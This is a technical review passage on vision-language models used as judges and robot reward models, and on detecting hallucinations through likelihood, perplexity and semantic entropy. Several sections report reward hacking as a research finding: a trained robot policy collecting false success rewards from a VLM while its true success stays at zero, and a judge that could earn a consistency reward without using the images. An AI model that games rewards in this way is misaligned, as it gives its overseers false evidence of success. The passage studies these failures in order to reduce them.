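Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, give a formal definition of a judge that ignores the image. The judge receives a prompt and two responses, any of which may contain images, and gives the responses a pair of scores, s. Let x stand for all the text it receives and v for all the images. Visual grounding fails if the judge is more accurate than chance and yet

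$$P(s \mid x, v) \approx P(s \mid x),$$

where P is the probability the judge gives to each possible pair of scores, and the right-hand side leaves out the images. This is a stricter test than comparing accuracy with and without images, because a judge's scores could change a great deal while the number of correct verdicts stayed the same.

The MJ1 paper attributes ungrounded verdicts to the order in which a judge writes. Earlier studies found that a VLM pays less attention to the visual tokens as its output grows, and the scores usually come last. MJ1 therefore follows a fixed sequence: it describes the images, lists the claims in each response, checks each claim against its descriptions, evaluates both responses, and only then scores each from 1 to 10. Prompting a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to follow this sequence, without further training, raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500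 comparisons of edited images. On 500 comparisons that involved reasoning, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.1%, a difference of about nine verdicts, which could be chance.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for correct verdicts, the right format and consistency. To measure consistency, a program swapped the two responses, along with every mention of them in the judge's notes, and the judge repeated the evaluation and scoring. It earned a point if it still preferred the same response. Before the team added this reward, the judge chose the first response about twice as often as the second. The finished judge scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 4,000 comparisons, and outperformed Gemini 3 Pro.

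The swap detects a preference for the first position but not for certain wording. A judge that always chose the longer response would pass every time. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could earn the reward with coherent notes that have nothing to do with the images, though they think this would be difficult. They also say the method needs training examples that can't be decided from the text alone.

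Their evidence that consistency reflects use of the images comes from the untrained model. Its answers were most consistent when it was given the right images, less so with a blank grey image, and least with images from other examples. With the grey or mismatched images, its accuracy was close to chance, so the benchmark is hard to answer from the text alone, unlike the preference datasets that Li and colleagues studied. This makes the trained judge's score more credible, but the test doesn't show how much of that score depends on the images, because it was run on the model before training.

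### Preference labels that favour hedged wording

Many preference labels now come from AI judges, whose biases can enter the data even when the judges see the image. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 answers to questions from a hallucination benchmark, all generated by LLaVA-1.5, an older 7-billion-parameter VLM. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image", but otherwise left the claims unchanged. Three judges then graded both versions.

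| Judge | Original score | Score with added phrases | Flagged as hallucinated, original | Flagged with added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 63.5% | 60.4% |

All three increases in score were statistically significant. The number of flagged answers changed by only one to three, too few to mean much. Whether the claims stayed the same is also debatable. "There appears to be a dog" commits the writer to less than "there is a dog", so a judge could reasonably be more lenient if there is no dog. The stock opening gives no such reason for leniency, but the experiment did not test it separately from the hedging.

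The effect on training is a bigger concern. In preference pairs from VLFeedback labelled by AI judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5 on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred answers without a separate reward model. Afterwards, the model hedged 2.3 times as often and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often. A policy can learn to hedge more without describing images more accurately.

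As an alternative, they label pairs by how well an answer's internal features match those of the image. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, reserves some features for images, some for text, and some for concepts that both can express. If $S_T$ is the set of shared features that the answer activates and $S_V$ the set that the image activates, the grounding score is

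$$\frac{|S_V \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}.$$

An answer that activates ten shared features, eight of which the image also activates, scores 0.8. The higher-scoring answer is labeled as preferred. Hedging phrases mostly activate text features, which the score leaves out. In tests with three VLMs and three benchmarks, training on these labels reduced hallucinations more than training on the judges' labels did. However, the score may be less useful for judging whether a robot has finished a task, because it measures shared concepts, and "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is closed" have nearly all their concepts in common.

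### A success that did not happen

Robot rewards depend on that kind of distinction. In the episode described earlier, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 although the drawer had stayed shut. Lee and colleagues examined two more of its mistakes. In one, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave 2. In the other, the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the model gave 5 although the last frame showed the toy still hanging above the towel.

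The researchers also asked the model to describe these two videos. It described the scenery well, and in both drawer videos it correctly reported the wooden box, its black handle and a can labelled "Green Beans" in the background. Its mistakes were about the events, such as the grasp and pull it invented in the video of the closed drawer. Its description of the open drawer video ended with the gripper in front of the handle, ready to grasp it. In the monkey video, it reported that the gripper had lowered the toy onto the towel.

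Each description agreed with the wrong grade, which suggests that the model misperceived what happened rather than misapplied the grading rules. Lee and colleagues think it filled in a typical story from partial evidence. That explanation fits the closed-drawer and monkey examples, but not the open-drawer example, where the typical story would have been correct. Three selected examples can't show how common each kind of error is, and the model wrote its descriptions in response to a separate prompt, so they may not reflect how it reached its grades.

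Lee and colleagues benchmarked 22 VLMs by measuring the average distance between each model's grade and the correct one on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was off by 0.91 on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, and the team's own 8-billion-parameter reward model by 0.67. Errors varied widely with the robot and the scene. GPT-5, for example, was off by 0.28 on one set of videos and by 1.37 on another.

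Examples of failure were essential for training the reward model. Besides the examples with changed commands, the team made others by cutting successful videos short. When they left out both kinds, the average error of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.85 to 1.45, even though the training data still included real failures from one type of robot.

An average error of this kind weights mistakes in both directions equally. A failure graded 5 and a success graded 1 are both off by 4 points, but they can affect a policy very differently.

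### A policy that collected false rewards

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on Assemble-Nut, a task that requires picking up a nut and placing it on a peg. At every step, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL received frames of the episode so far and output 1 if it judged the task complete or 0 if not. They trained the policy on these outputs, while the simulator recorded true success separately. Over five runs, the reward from the VLM rose while true success stayed at zero.

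The VLM's error rates help explain why. On clips from three successful demonstrations, it answered 1 for 5.3% of those showing an unfinished task but only 0.6% of those showing a finished one, so it was about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished assembly. If the same rates held during training, a policy would have received less reward for finishing the task than for stopping short. False rewards were also unusually easy to collect because the VLM could give one at every step. Gumbsch and colleagues chose this set-up to make the problem visible. In their other experiments, the VLM gave one reward at the end of each episode.

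They attribute the failure to false positives. But the VLM also missed nearly every true success, so the policy would have had little to learn from even without the false rewards. Another of their tasks, placing a can in a container, separates the two causes better because the VLM recognised every completed clip, at least in the demonstrations. It also rewarded 26.1% of the unfinished clips, sometimes as soon as the robot had picked up the can, and the policy trained on its rewards still struggled.

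### Why false positives did more harm than missed successes

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared the two kinds of error directly in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They trained agents on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of actions, such as climbing a ladder and fetching a key, before earning anything. To control the errors exactly, they replaced the VLM with simulated rewards calculated from the player's position. Most of the agents also received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The last column below measures total reward over training, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher.

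| Extra rewards | Reached the goal | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | failed |
| Correct rewards for each subgoal | 100% | 0.287 |
| Exploration bonus only | 100% | 0.550 |
| Bonus and correct subgoal rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Bonus and small rewards for coming near a subgoal | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Bonus and subgoal rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the exploration bonus as having a reward model that misses every success. Missing every success lowered the learning score from 0.608 to 0.550, whereas small false rewards lowered it to 0.183. When the agent could earn rewards in any order, it kept pursuing the final instruction, to walk to the door, without first collecting the key that opens it. It would have earned the most by completing every step, but it rarely did.

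The first two rows limit this conclusion. Without the exploration bonus, an agent that received no subgoal rewards never reached the goal, and correct rewards alone raised the success rate to 100%. Missed successes do little harm only if the agent has some other way of finding the goal, such as an exploration bonus or a starting policy that sometimes succeeds.

The team found similar problems with real models. They fine-tuned CLIP to measure how well the agent's behaviour matched an instruction, but its scores stayed high when they played a video backwards or added "do not" to the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, it gave rewards over large areas of the screen, including for falling off cliffs. Across three games, two agents with such rewards scored 41% and 49% lower than an agent with only an exploration bonus. In one of these games, Crafter, the agents did badly even though about 98%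 of the rewards were correct on validation data. However, the fixed list of instructions also held the agents back in Crafter, whichever reward model they used, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

False positives harm training more than false negatives because the policy influences which situations the reward model judges next. Suppose a robot can fail in a hundred ways, and the VLM wrongly rewards five of them every time. On a test set with one video of each failure, the false positive rate is 5%. If the policy happens to find one of the five and learns to repeat it, the rate during training climbs towards 100%. Suppose instead that the VLM misses half of all true successes but never rewards a failure. A success still earns 0.5 on average and a failure earns nothing, so training still favours success, but learning is slower.

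Huang and colleagues make a similar argument mathematically, using a theory in which the added reward acts as an estimate h(s) of how much reward the agent can still obtain from state s. Errors in h cause part of the gap between the trained policy π and the best policy π*. This part is at most

$$(1-\lambda)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right).$$

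$V^*$ is the most reward obtainable in the original task, $\tilde V^*$ is the most obtainable once training adds h, and λ, between 0 and 1, is higher when training relies less on h. The first sum grows when h is too low along the best policy's path. The second grows when h is too high along the current policy's path. If h is suitably cautious, the second sum can't be positive. If h is too high in some states, the policy may move towards them and make the second sum larger still.

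This is an upper limit on the damage, so a larger value doesn't necessarily mean that learning will be slower. Missed successes also count toward the limit, through the first sum. But only the second sum depends on where the current policy goes, so only overestimates can reinforce themselves in this way.

### Trading missed successes for fewer false ones

If false rewards do more harm, a stricter reward model may train a better policy even if it misses more successes. Huang and colleagues' version, BiMI, pays only once for each instruction, and only if the match with the agent's behaviour exceeds a high threshold. It also subtracts f, the share of recent steps on which that instruction passed the threshold:

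$$r = \max(\mathbf{1}[\text{match} \ge \text{threshold}] - f,\; 0).$$

If an instruction seems fulfilled 40% of the time, subtracting that frequency reduces its reward from 1 to 0.6. With one of the two reward models, this raised the score from 12.4 to 37.5 in Minigrid, a game of simple rooms and objects, but lowered it from 9.4 to 8.0 in Crafter. Players in Crafter must drink repeatedly to survive, and the subtraction penalises such repetition.

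Gumbsch and colleagues instead change the instruction that the VLM receives. A second VLM sees successful demonstrations and examples of the first one's mistakes, and proposes a new wording. The method keeps the wording if it improves

$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate},$$

which gives a hundred times as much weight to withholding false rewards as to recognising successes. (Raising the threshold on the probability of "yes" is another way to make this trade.) For the can, the new instruction required that the gripper had let go. On the demonstrations, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, and the share of successes recognised fell from 100% to 68.8%. The policy trained on these rewards did better than the one trained with the original instruction, even though the VLM now missed almost a third of the successes.

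The zero is probably optimistic, because the method used the same clips to choose the wording. Some of the chosen instructions also describe the scene wrongly. One describes a blue stick as red, and another counts a box as closed only if the robot has also lifted it off the table. Such wording may work only while the scene looks like the demonstrations, a risk Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge.

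Gumbsch and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. The policy trained with the optimised instruction succeeded about as often as one trained with rewards based on the measured position of the robot's hand. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. Lee and colleagues' reward model had worked well on their own robot, but it did not produce consistent success when Gumbsch and colleagues tried it on simulated tasks. They suspect that what it learned from videos of real robots did not carry over to simulation.

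## What likelihood and perplexity can detect

When a VLM is uncertain between two readings of an image, it usually splits its token probability between them. Suppose it is copying a blurred digit and gives "3" a probability of 0.55 and "8" a probability of 0.40. Whichever digit it writes will have a much lower probability than it would give a sharply printed 3. If the model is well calibrated, about 45% of the digits it writes with a probability of 0.55 are wrong, so an engineer who sorts outputs by likelihood should find more errors among the least likely ones.

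The check also takes little extra computation, because the model already calculates these probabilities when it generates text. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of hallucination detectors for text-only language models, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored 100 answers by perplexity in 4.5 seconds without generating any extra text. This advantage depends on access to the model's token distribution. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a commercial interface withholds it, the user has to estimate token entropy by generating many answers.

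### A test on 1,400 statements

In *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025) tested how well token probabilities identify false statements about images. They asked two versions of LLaVA to describe images thoroughly and kept 350 descriptions that each contained at least one hallucination. Seven students took four statements from each description, such as "There is a handbag", and checked them against the image. Of the 1,400 statements, 42.9% were hallucinated.

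For each statement, the researchers collected the probabilities of the tokens in the matching part of the description, typically a sentence or clause. They summarised these probabilities by their mean, their standard deviation, the mean of their logarithms (from which perplexity is calculated), the mean of their exponentials and the strongest frequencies in the sequence. They then trained three standard classifiers (logistic regression, a support vector machine and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees) on 1,000 labelled statements to predict whether a statement was hallucinated.

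For comparison, they showed a VLM the image and the statement, asked whether the statement was correct, and used the relative probability of "Yes". They did this with LLaVA itself and with PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM from Google.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 58.9–60.6% |
| Token probabilities, with and without the image | 59.9–61.5% |
| LLaVA's answer | 63.2% |
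| LLaVA's answer and token probabilities | 64.7–66.0% |
| PaliGemma's answer | 75.7% |

Token probabilities carry some information, but at best they rank a hallucinated statement as more suspect than a true one about six times in ten. This performance is close only to that of LLaVA, which is poor at checking its own statements, although Azachi and colleagues describe it as comparable to that of strong VLMs. Adding token probabilities to PaliGemma's answer raised the AUROC to 76.1% at most.

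The second row of the table shows whether it helps to account for the language prior. A word like "of" after "in front" is nearly certain with or without the image, so its high probability gives no information about the image. The researchers fed each description back into LLaVA's language model without the image or the instruction, and recorded the probability of every token again. The extra features added about one point, which was not statistically significant. The two sets of probabilities had an average rank correlation of 0.74, so words that were hard to predict with the image were mostly also hard to predict without it.

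When the classifiers received the full lists of probabilities, the best way to combine the ordinary and text-only probabilities was to subtract the text-only one from the ordinary one for each token. But the classifiers did worse with the full lists than with the summaries.

### How an average hides a false object

Averaging could be one reason for these weak results. Take two invented captions of 20 tokens each. In one, the model gave 19 tokens a probability of 0.9, but the last token names an object that isn't in the image and has a probability of 0.2. The other caption is entirely true, with 16 tokens at 0.9 and four at 0.5. Their perplexities are

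$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{19\ln 0.9+\ln 0.2}{20}\Big)\approx 1.20, \qquad \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{16\ln 0.9+4\ln 0.5}{20}\Big)\approx 1.25.$$

The caption with the false object has the lower perplexity, so it looks better. The true caption has higher perplexity because the model had several good ways to phrase it. For example, "couch" and "sofa" might each get a probability of 0.5 when the model is uncertain only about which word to use.

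Other scores give different results for the two captions. The table also shows perplexity over content words alone, assuming that each caption has five and that the false object is one of them.

| Score | Caption with a false object | True caption | More suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.20 | 1.25 | True caption |
| Standard deviation of the probabilities | 0.15 | 0.16 | True caption |
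| Lowest token probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | False caption |
| Content words only, if the 0.5 tokens are other words | 1.50 | 1.11 | False caption |
| Content words only, if the 0.5 tokens are content words | 1.50 | 1.78 | True caption |

The minimum token probability works here, but a single unusual word can cause a true caption to be flagged, and longer captions are more likely to contain one. If 1% of the tokens in true captions have a probability below 0.2, and these occur independently, then 18% of true 20-token captions and 63% of true 100-token captions contain at least one. Restricting the score to content words removes the easily predicted filler, but the score still does not distinguish a choice between two synonyms from a choice between two objects.

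Tests on VLMs fit the idea that averages work worse on longer text. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses simple averages as baselines for a detector trained on the model's internal activations and labelled examples. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over four VLMs.

| Task | Average probability | Average entropy | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about objects (POPE) | 64.3% | 78.1% | 95.9% |
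| Yes-or-no questions, including attributes and relations (AMBER) | 63.4% | 63.8% | 84.5% |
| Parts of detailed descriptions (M-HalDetect) | 59.9% | 56.9% | 86.7% |
| Image captions (COCO) | 56.9% | 56.8% | 75.0% |

Both averages did best on POPE and were close to chance on captions. Answer length can't fully explain this, since average entropy also did much worse on AMBER than on POPE, and both benchmarks have short answers. The trained detector's results show that the models' activations contained far more information about errors than these averages captured.

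Another baseline, MetaToken, uses statistics from the tokens that name objects. It scored 67.8% on captions, about 11 points more than either average. Some of that gain may come from focusing on those tokens, but MetaToken is also trained on labelled examples, unlike the averages. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) similarly targets individual invented entities in text-only models, and its baselines include token perplexity and entropy.

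Poor image quality made the averages less useful. Zhang and colleagues rotated, blurred or changed the brightness of the test images in ways that left the correct labels unchanged. A robot's camera often produces such images. With LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC of average entropy on POPE fell from 77.4% to 53.1%, while the trained detector's fell from 96.5% to 88.8%. Altered images may also make the model less certain of its correct answers, so that high entropy no longer singles out the errors.

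### Reading more than the first token

A detector can also learn which patterns of token scores accompany errors. Earlier researchers had trained a linear classifier on the scores that a VLM gives to every word in its vocabulary when it writes the first token of an answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, extended this to the first ten tokens. In their method, Multi-Token Reliability Estimation (MTRE), a small trained network reads the roughly 32,000 scores at each token t and estimates the probability $p_t$ that the answer is reliable. MTRE then adds up the evidence:

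$$\Lambda = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

The method accepts the answer if Λ is zero or more. If $p_t$ is 0.6 at each of ten tokens, each token adds 0.405 and Λ is 4.05, which corresponds to a 98% probability that the answer is reliable. That probability is too high, because the formula treats neighbouring tokens as independent evidence when they largely provide the same information.

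The extra tokens helped on some tasks but not others. MAD-Bench contains misleading questions, such as what three cats are doing when the picture shows two. The first token was enough to tell these from normal questions, and both methods had AUROCs of about 94–96%. When a VLM judged its own earlier answer to an open-ended MAD-Bench question, MTRE detected wrong judgments with an AUROC of 82.4%, compared with 78.6% for the first token alone. MTRE also improved detection of errors in counting overlapping circles, from 87.1% to 92.4%, but made no difference for answers to MathVista's visual maths problems.

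Zollicoffer and colleagues report an average gain of 9.4 points for MTRE over the first-token method, but nearly every difference in their main results is smaller. MTRE requires labelled examples and the full set of scores at each token, and they tested it only on four older open models with about 7 billion parameters each. It would miss a false object in the fifteenth token of a caption, because that token comes after the ones it examines.

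### The probability of a one-word verdict

Averaging is not a problem if all the uncertainty falls on one word, as in TOPReward, the robot reward based on the probability of "True". Chen and colleagues also tried the likelihood of the whole instruction given the video, which worked less well. They suspect that the model assigns a high probability to the name of any object visible in the video. If the instruction is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes likely as soon as an apple appears, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

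The team checked that the reward depends on the instruction and does not simply rise with time. On 150 successful episodes, the average log-probability of "True" was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, or probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The model must therefore have compared the instruction with the video. But an instruction from another task will often mention different objects, so recognising the objects may have been enough to tell the right instruction from the wrong one.

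Telling successful attempts from failed ones is harder and closer to a reward's purpose. On 150 successes and 129 failures, TOPReward reached an AUROC of 93.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 96.5% with the 32-billion-parameter version. Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data, scored 93.0%.

The score in this test combined how much the log-probability of "True" rose relative to "False" over the episode with how strongly the model preferred "Yes" to "No" when asked about the full video, so it was not the plain reward. This difference may partly explain TOPReward's poor result in Liang and colleagues' test, which used its final score on different videos.

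Chen and colleagues then used the reward to train a real robot arm by imitation. For each of six tasks they recorded 50 demonstrations, and weighted each step by how much the reward r had changed:

$$w_t = \min\{\exp(0.2\,(r_t - r_{t-1})),\; 2\}.$$

A step that raised the log-probability by 2 received a weight of 1.49, and one that lowered it by 2 received 0.67. Weighted imitation did better than ordinary imitation on all six tasks. With credit for partial success, the score out of 10 trials rose from 7 to 10 for placing a doll in a box and from 2 to 3 for placing a toy car in one. With so few trials, the size of these gains is uncertain. The robot only copied recorded demonstrations and never searched for behaviour that would raise the log-probability, so the experiment could not reveal the kind of exploitation that occurred on the nut assembly task.

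The probability of "True" depends on the prompt's format as well as the video. Putting the same prompt into the model's usual chat format lowered the reward's rank correlation with time from 0.945 to 0.500 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface always imposes a chat format, TOPReward scored 0.430, below the 0.572 from asking the model for progress numbers.

### Uncertainty about meaning

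Perplexity rises when a model splits probability between "couch" and "sofa", even though the two words mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to detect confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. OpenHalDet includes a version of semantic entropy.

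1. The model answers the same question five times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second model checks each pair of answers and groups them together if each implies the other.
3. A program adds up the probability $p_c$ of the answers in each group c, and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

Suppose the question is what a robot is holding, and the answers are "a cup", "a mug", "the mug", "a cup" and "a bottle". If the second model treats a cup and a mug as the same thing and all five answers have equal weight, the groups have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy is 0.50. If the last answer had also been "a mug", the semantic entropy would be zero, even if the model had split its probability evenly between "cup" and "mug".

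Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about a question, whereas perplexity scores a particular text. This difference matters for reward data, where the text often already exists. The semantic entropy would be 0.50 whether the dataset's answer was "a bottle" or "a cup". *HEDGE* (2025), which applies these methods to questions about images, also includes RadFlag, a measure that depends on the answer. RadFlag is the share of sampled answers whose meaning differs from the answer being tested, so "a bottle" would score 80% and "a cup" 20%.

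Long captions are also difficult because two captions that each make ten claims rarely imply each other, so each sample tends to form its own group. With five equally weighted samples, the entropy is then at its maximum, 1.61, for nearly every image. Avoiding this would require splitting the captions into separate claims and asking about each one.

Sampling also makes the method slow. In OpenHalDet's measurements, semantic entropy took 443.8 seconds per 100 questions, nearly a hundred times as long as perplexity, and required an average of 224 extra tokens per question. At those rates, checking a million answers would take about 12 hours with perplexity and 51 days with semantic entropy.

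Even unlimited sampling would not catch every error. If the model calls a cup a bottle every time, all the answers have the same meaning and the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next.

### Rankings that change with the task and the model

Li, Fang and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including trivia questions, summaries, computer code and instructions for software tools. None of the datasets involves images, so the results can't show how well the detectors identify answers that ignore an image. But every detector scored the same answers and was evaluated against the same labels, so the results can show whether one method is reliably better than another. The table shows the average AUROC over all 17 datasets. Self-evaluation means asking the model whether its answer is correct and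 using the probability of its verdict.

| Model | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73.2% | 69.7% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 66.4% | 67.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 64.8% | 71.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 68.6% | 70.6% | 58.4% |

Perplexity beat self-evaluation on the larger Llama model and lost to it on the other three models. The differences between tasks were larger. On the larger Llama model, perplexity scored 83.2% for detecting errors in software tool use, and self-evaluation scored 62.9%. On code from the smaller Llama model, perplexity scored 54.4% and self-evaluation 77.4%. An engineer who relied on either result alone could easily choose the wrong detector for the other task.

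Semantic entropy had the lowest average on all four models, despite the extra computation it requires. This conflicts with the earlier result for a small Llama model, where it far outperformed mean token entropy. The implementation may matter, since OpenHalDet used only five samples and had to replace the model that some earlier versions use to compare meanings. MIND, a classifier trained on the models' internal activations, was much more consistent, with averages between 74.2% and 75.7%, but it needed labelled answers from each dataset.

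The benchmark's scoring also favours every method. Li, Fang and colleagues used the test set to choose whether high or low values of each score indicate a wrong answer, and none of the AUROCs in their main results is below 50%. If wrong answers on some dataset had lower perplexity than right ones, the benchmark could still count this as successful detection. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's 33% for perplexity on maths problems would become 67% if the score were reversed in this way, but an engineer without labelled data would not know to reverse it.

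Results differed widely even between two sets of factual questions. With the larger Llama model, perplexity scored 91.0% on TriviaQA but only 61.6% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite falsehoods that people often repeat. A falsehood that appears many times in a model's training data can be as predictable to the model as the truth.

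## Why likelihood misses confident ungrounded outputs

An image should help a VLM avoid repeating common falsehoods, but likelihood doesn't show whether the model used the image. Splitting the likelihood into two parts shows why.

### Two sources of a high probability

For an answer y to a question q about an image v,

$$\log p(y \mid v, q) = \log p(y \mid q) + \log \frac{p(y \mid v, q)}{p(y \mid q)}.$$

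The first term on the right is the log-probability of the answer given the question alone. The second is the change in log-probability when the image is added, which is negative if the image makes the answer less probable. The equation always holds because the text-only probability cancels out. If the answer has several tokens, each term is a sum over those tokens.

Suppose someone shows a VLM a photograph of a green banana and asks what colour it is. Without the photograph, the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 and "green" 0.05. With the photograph, those probabilities are 0.80 and 0.19. The table compares these invented figures with those for a question about a blue car, whose colour is harder to guess.

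| Answer | Probability without image | Probability with image | Text term | Image term | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana: "yellow" | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.105 | −0.118 | −0.223 |
| Banana: "green" | 0.05 | 0.19 | −2.996 | +1.335 | −1.661 |
| Car: "blue" | 0.20 | 0.80 | −1.609 | +1.386 | −0.223 |

Ranking the two banana answers by likelihood puts "yellow" first, while ranking them by the image term puts "green" first. The colour in the photograph did influence the model to some extent, since the photograph nearly quadrupled the probability of "green". But the question alone made "yellow" 18 times as probable as "green", and the photograph shifted the odds towards "green" by a factor of only 4.3, so "yellow" remained about four times as probable.

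The wrong answer about the banana and the right answer about the car have the same likelihood and perplexity (1.25), so no threshold on either score can separate them. But the image made the wrong answer less probable and the right one four times as probable.

A model can reasonably combine expectations with what the image shows. In a dark, blurred photograph of a fruit bowl, "yellow" may well be the better guess. In a clear photograph, the visible colour should outweigh any expectation, so the image term for "green" ought to be much larger than 1.335. If there is no image, the image term is zero for every answer and the likelihood comes entirely from the text, which is how a mirage can have a high likelihood.

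Likelihood should work better when the text does little to predict the answer. If cars came in eight equally common colours, the text term would be the same for each colour, and any difference in likelihood would come from the image. But the image term can't simply replace likelihood. If the image raises a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the word has an image term of 2.30, higher than that of "green", but is still almost certainly wrong.

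### Choosing answers with and without the image

In *LOOKBACK*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much the image affects a confidence score before proposing their own scoring method. They took 1,000 examples from VQAv2, which contains short questions about photographs, and 1,000 from CHAIR, which tests captions for invented objects. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 billion parameters, wrote 25 candidate responses to every example. The researchers then scored each candidate twice, with the image and without it.

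Self-Certainty measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the response. Unlike likelihood, it doesn't depend on which token the model wrote, but both tend to be high when a text is easy to predict.

The scores had nearly the same average and spread with and without the image. The same candidate ranked first both times in 36–64% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with the 4% expected from two unrelated scores. Cho and colleagues conclude that removing the image barely changes the selection. That is too strong, because the selection changed in more than a third of cases in every setting.

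The 4% also assumes that all 25 candidates are different. Short answers to the same question are often identical, and then even unrelated scores would agree more than 4% of the time. Duplicates can't explain the result for captions, which are rarely identical.

A prompt without an image is also unusual for a VLM, so the team repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5 but replaced the correct image with a random one. The top candidate stayed the same for 55% of the questions and 64% of the captions. The table shows how good the chosen responses were. Captions are scored by F1, which rewards naming the objects in the photograph and penalises invented ones.

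| Task | Random choice | Highest confidence, right image | Highest confidence, random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 questions | 60.4% | 65.7% | 63.1% |
| CHAIR captions | 71.5% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

With the wrong image, choosing by confidence kept about half of its benefit on the questions and all of it on the captions. So confidence helped to select better captions, but not by comparing them with the photograph. One plausible reason is that LLaVA had generated all the candidates from the right photograph. Most of their content would then fit the scene, and an invented object might be improbable given the rest of the caption. That check fails if the invented object usually appears in such scenes.

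Cho and colleagues also found that, for both models and both tasks, Self-Certainty was above average on auxiliaries, determiners, pronouns and conjunctions, and below average on nouns, adjectives and numerals. Filler words therefore raise the average here too. This doesn't prove that the models neglect the image, since even a model with perfect perception has more nouns than articles to choose from.

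### Confidence still beat random choice

The same research provides evidence in favour of confidence. Cho and colleagues also tested three VLMs on four benchmarks, with either 5 or 25 candidates per example. Choosing the candidate with the highest Self-Certainty beat random choice in 20 of the 24 combinations and did worse in three. The average gain was 2.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 0.8 for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.8 for InternVL3.

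These gains are small compared with what was possible. For LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, always choosing the best of the 25 candidates would have given 92.5%, whereas choosing by confidence gave 65.7%. Adding candidates did not help confidence-based selection, which gave 65.9% with only 5 candidates, even though the best possible result was then lower, at 84.1%.

Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, found a more direct link between confidence and use of the image. They ran several VLMs with and without the image and measured how much the models' internal representations changed. The representations changed more for correct and confident answers than for incorrect and uncertain ones. So on ordinary questions, high confidence is some evidence that the model used the image.

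However, this compares averages, so a minority of answers could still be confident because of the text. The link was also too weak for a good detector. Across seven VLMs, average token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 61–65% on four datasets, and a score based on the highest token probability did about as well.

### Images that contradict the expected answer

Likelihood should fail most clearly when the text suggests one answer and the image shows another. ViLP, a dataset of 300 questions made for this situation, pairs each question with a factual image, which agrees with the answer the text suggests, and counterfactual images, which require a different answer. In *VAUQ*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) used one image of each kind per question to test four measures of uncertainty on LLaVA-1.5: average token entropy, semantic entropy, the model's stated confidence,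 and how much its internal representations vary between sampled answers. All four did much worse on the counterfactual images.

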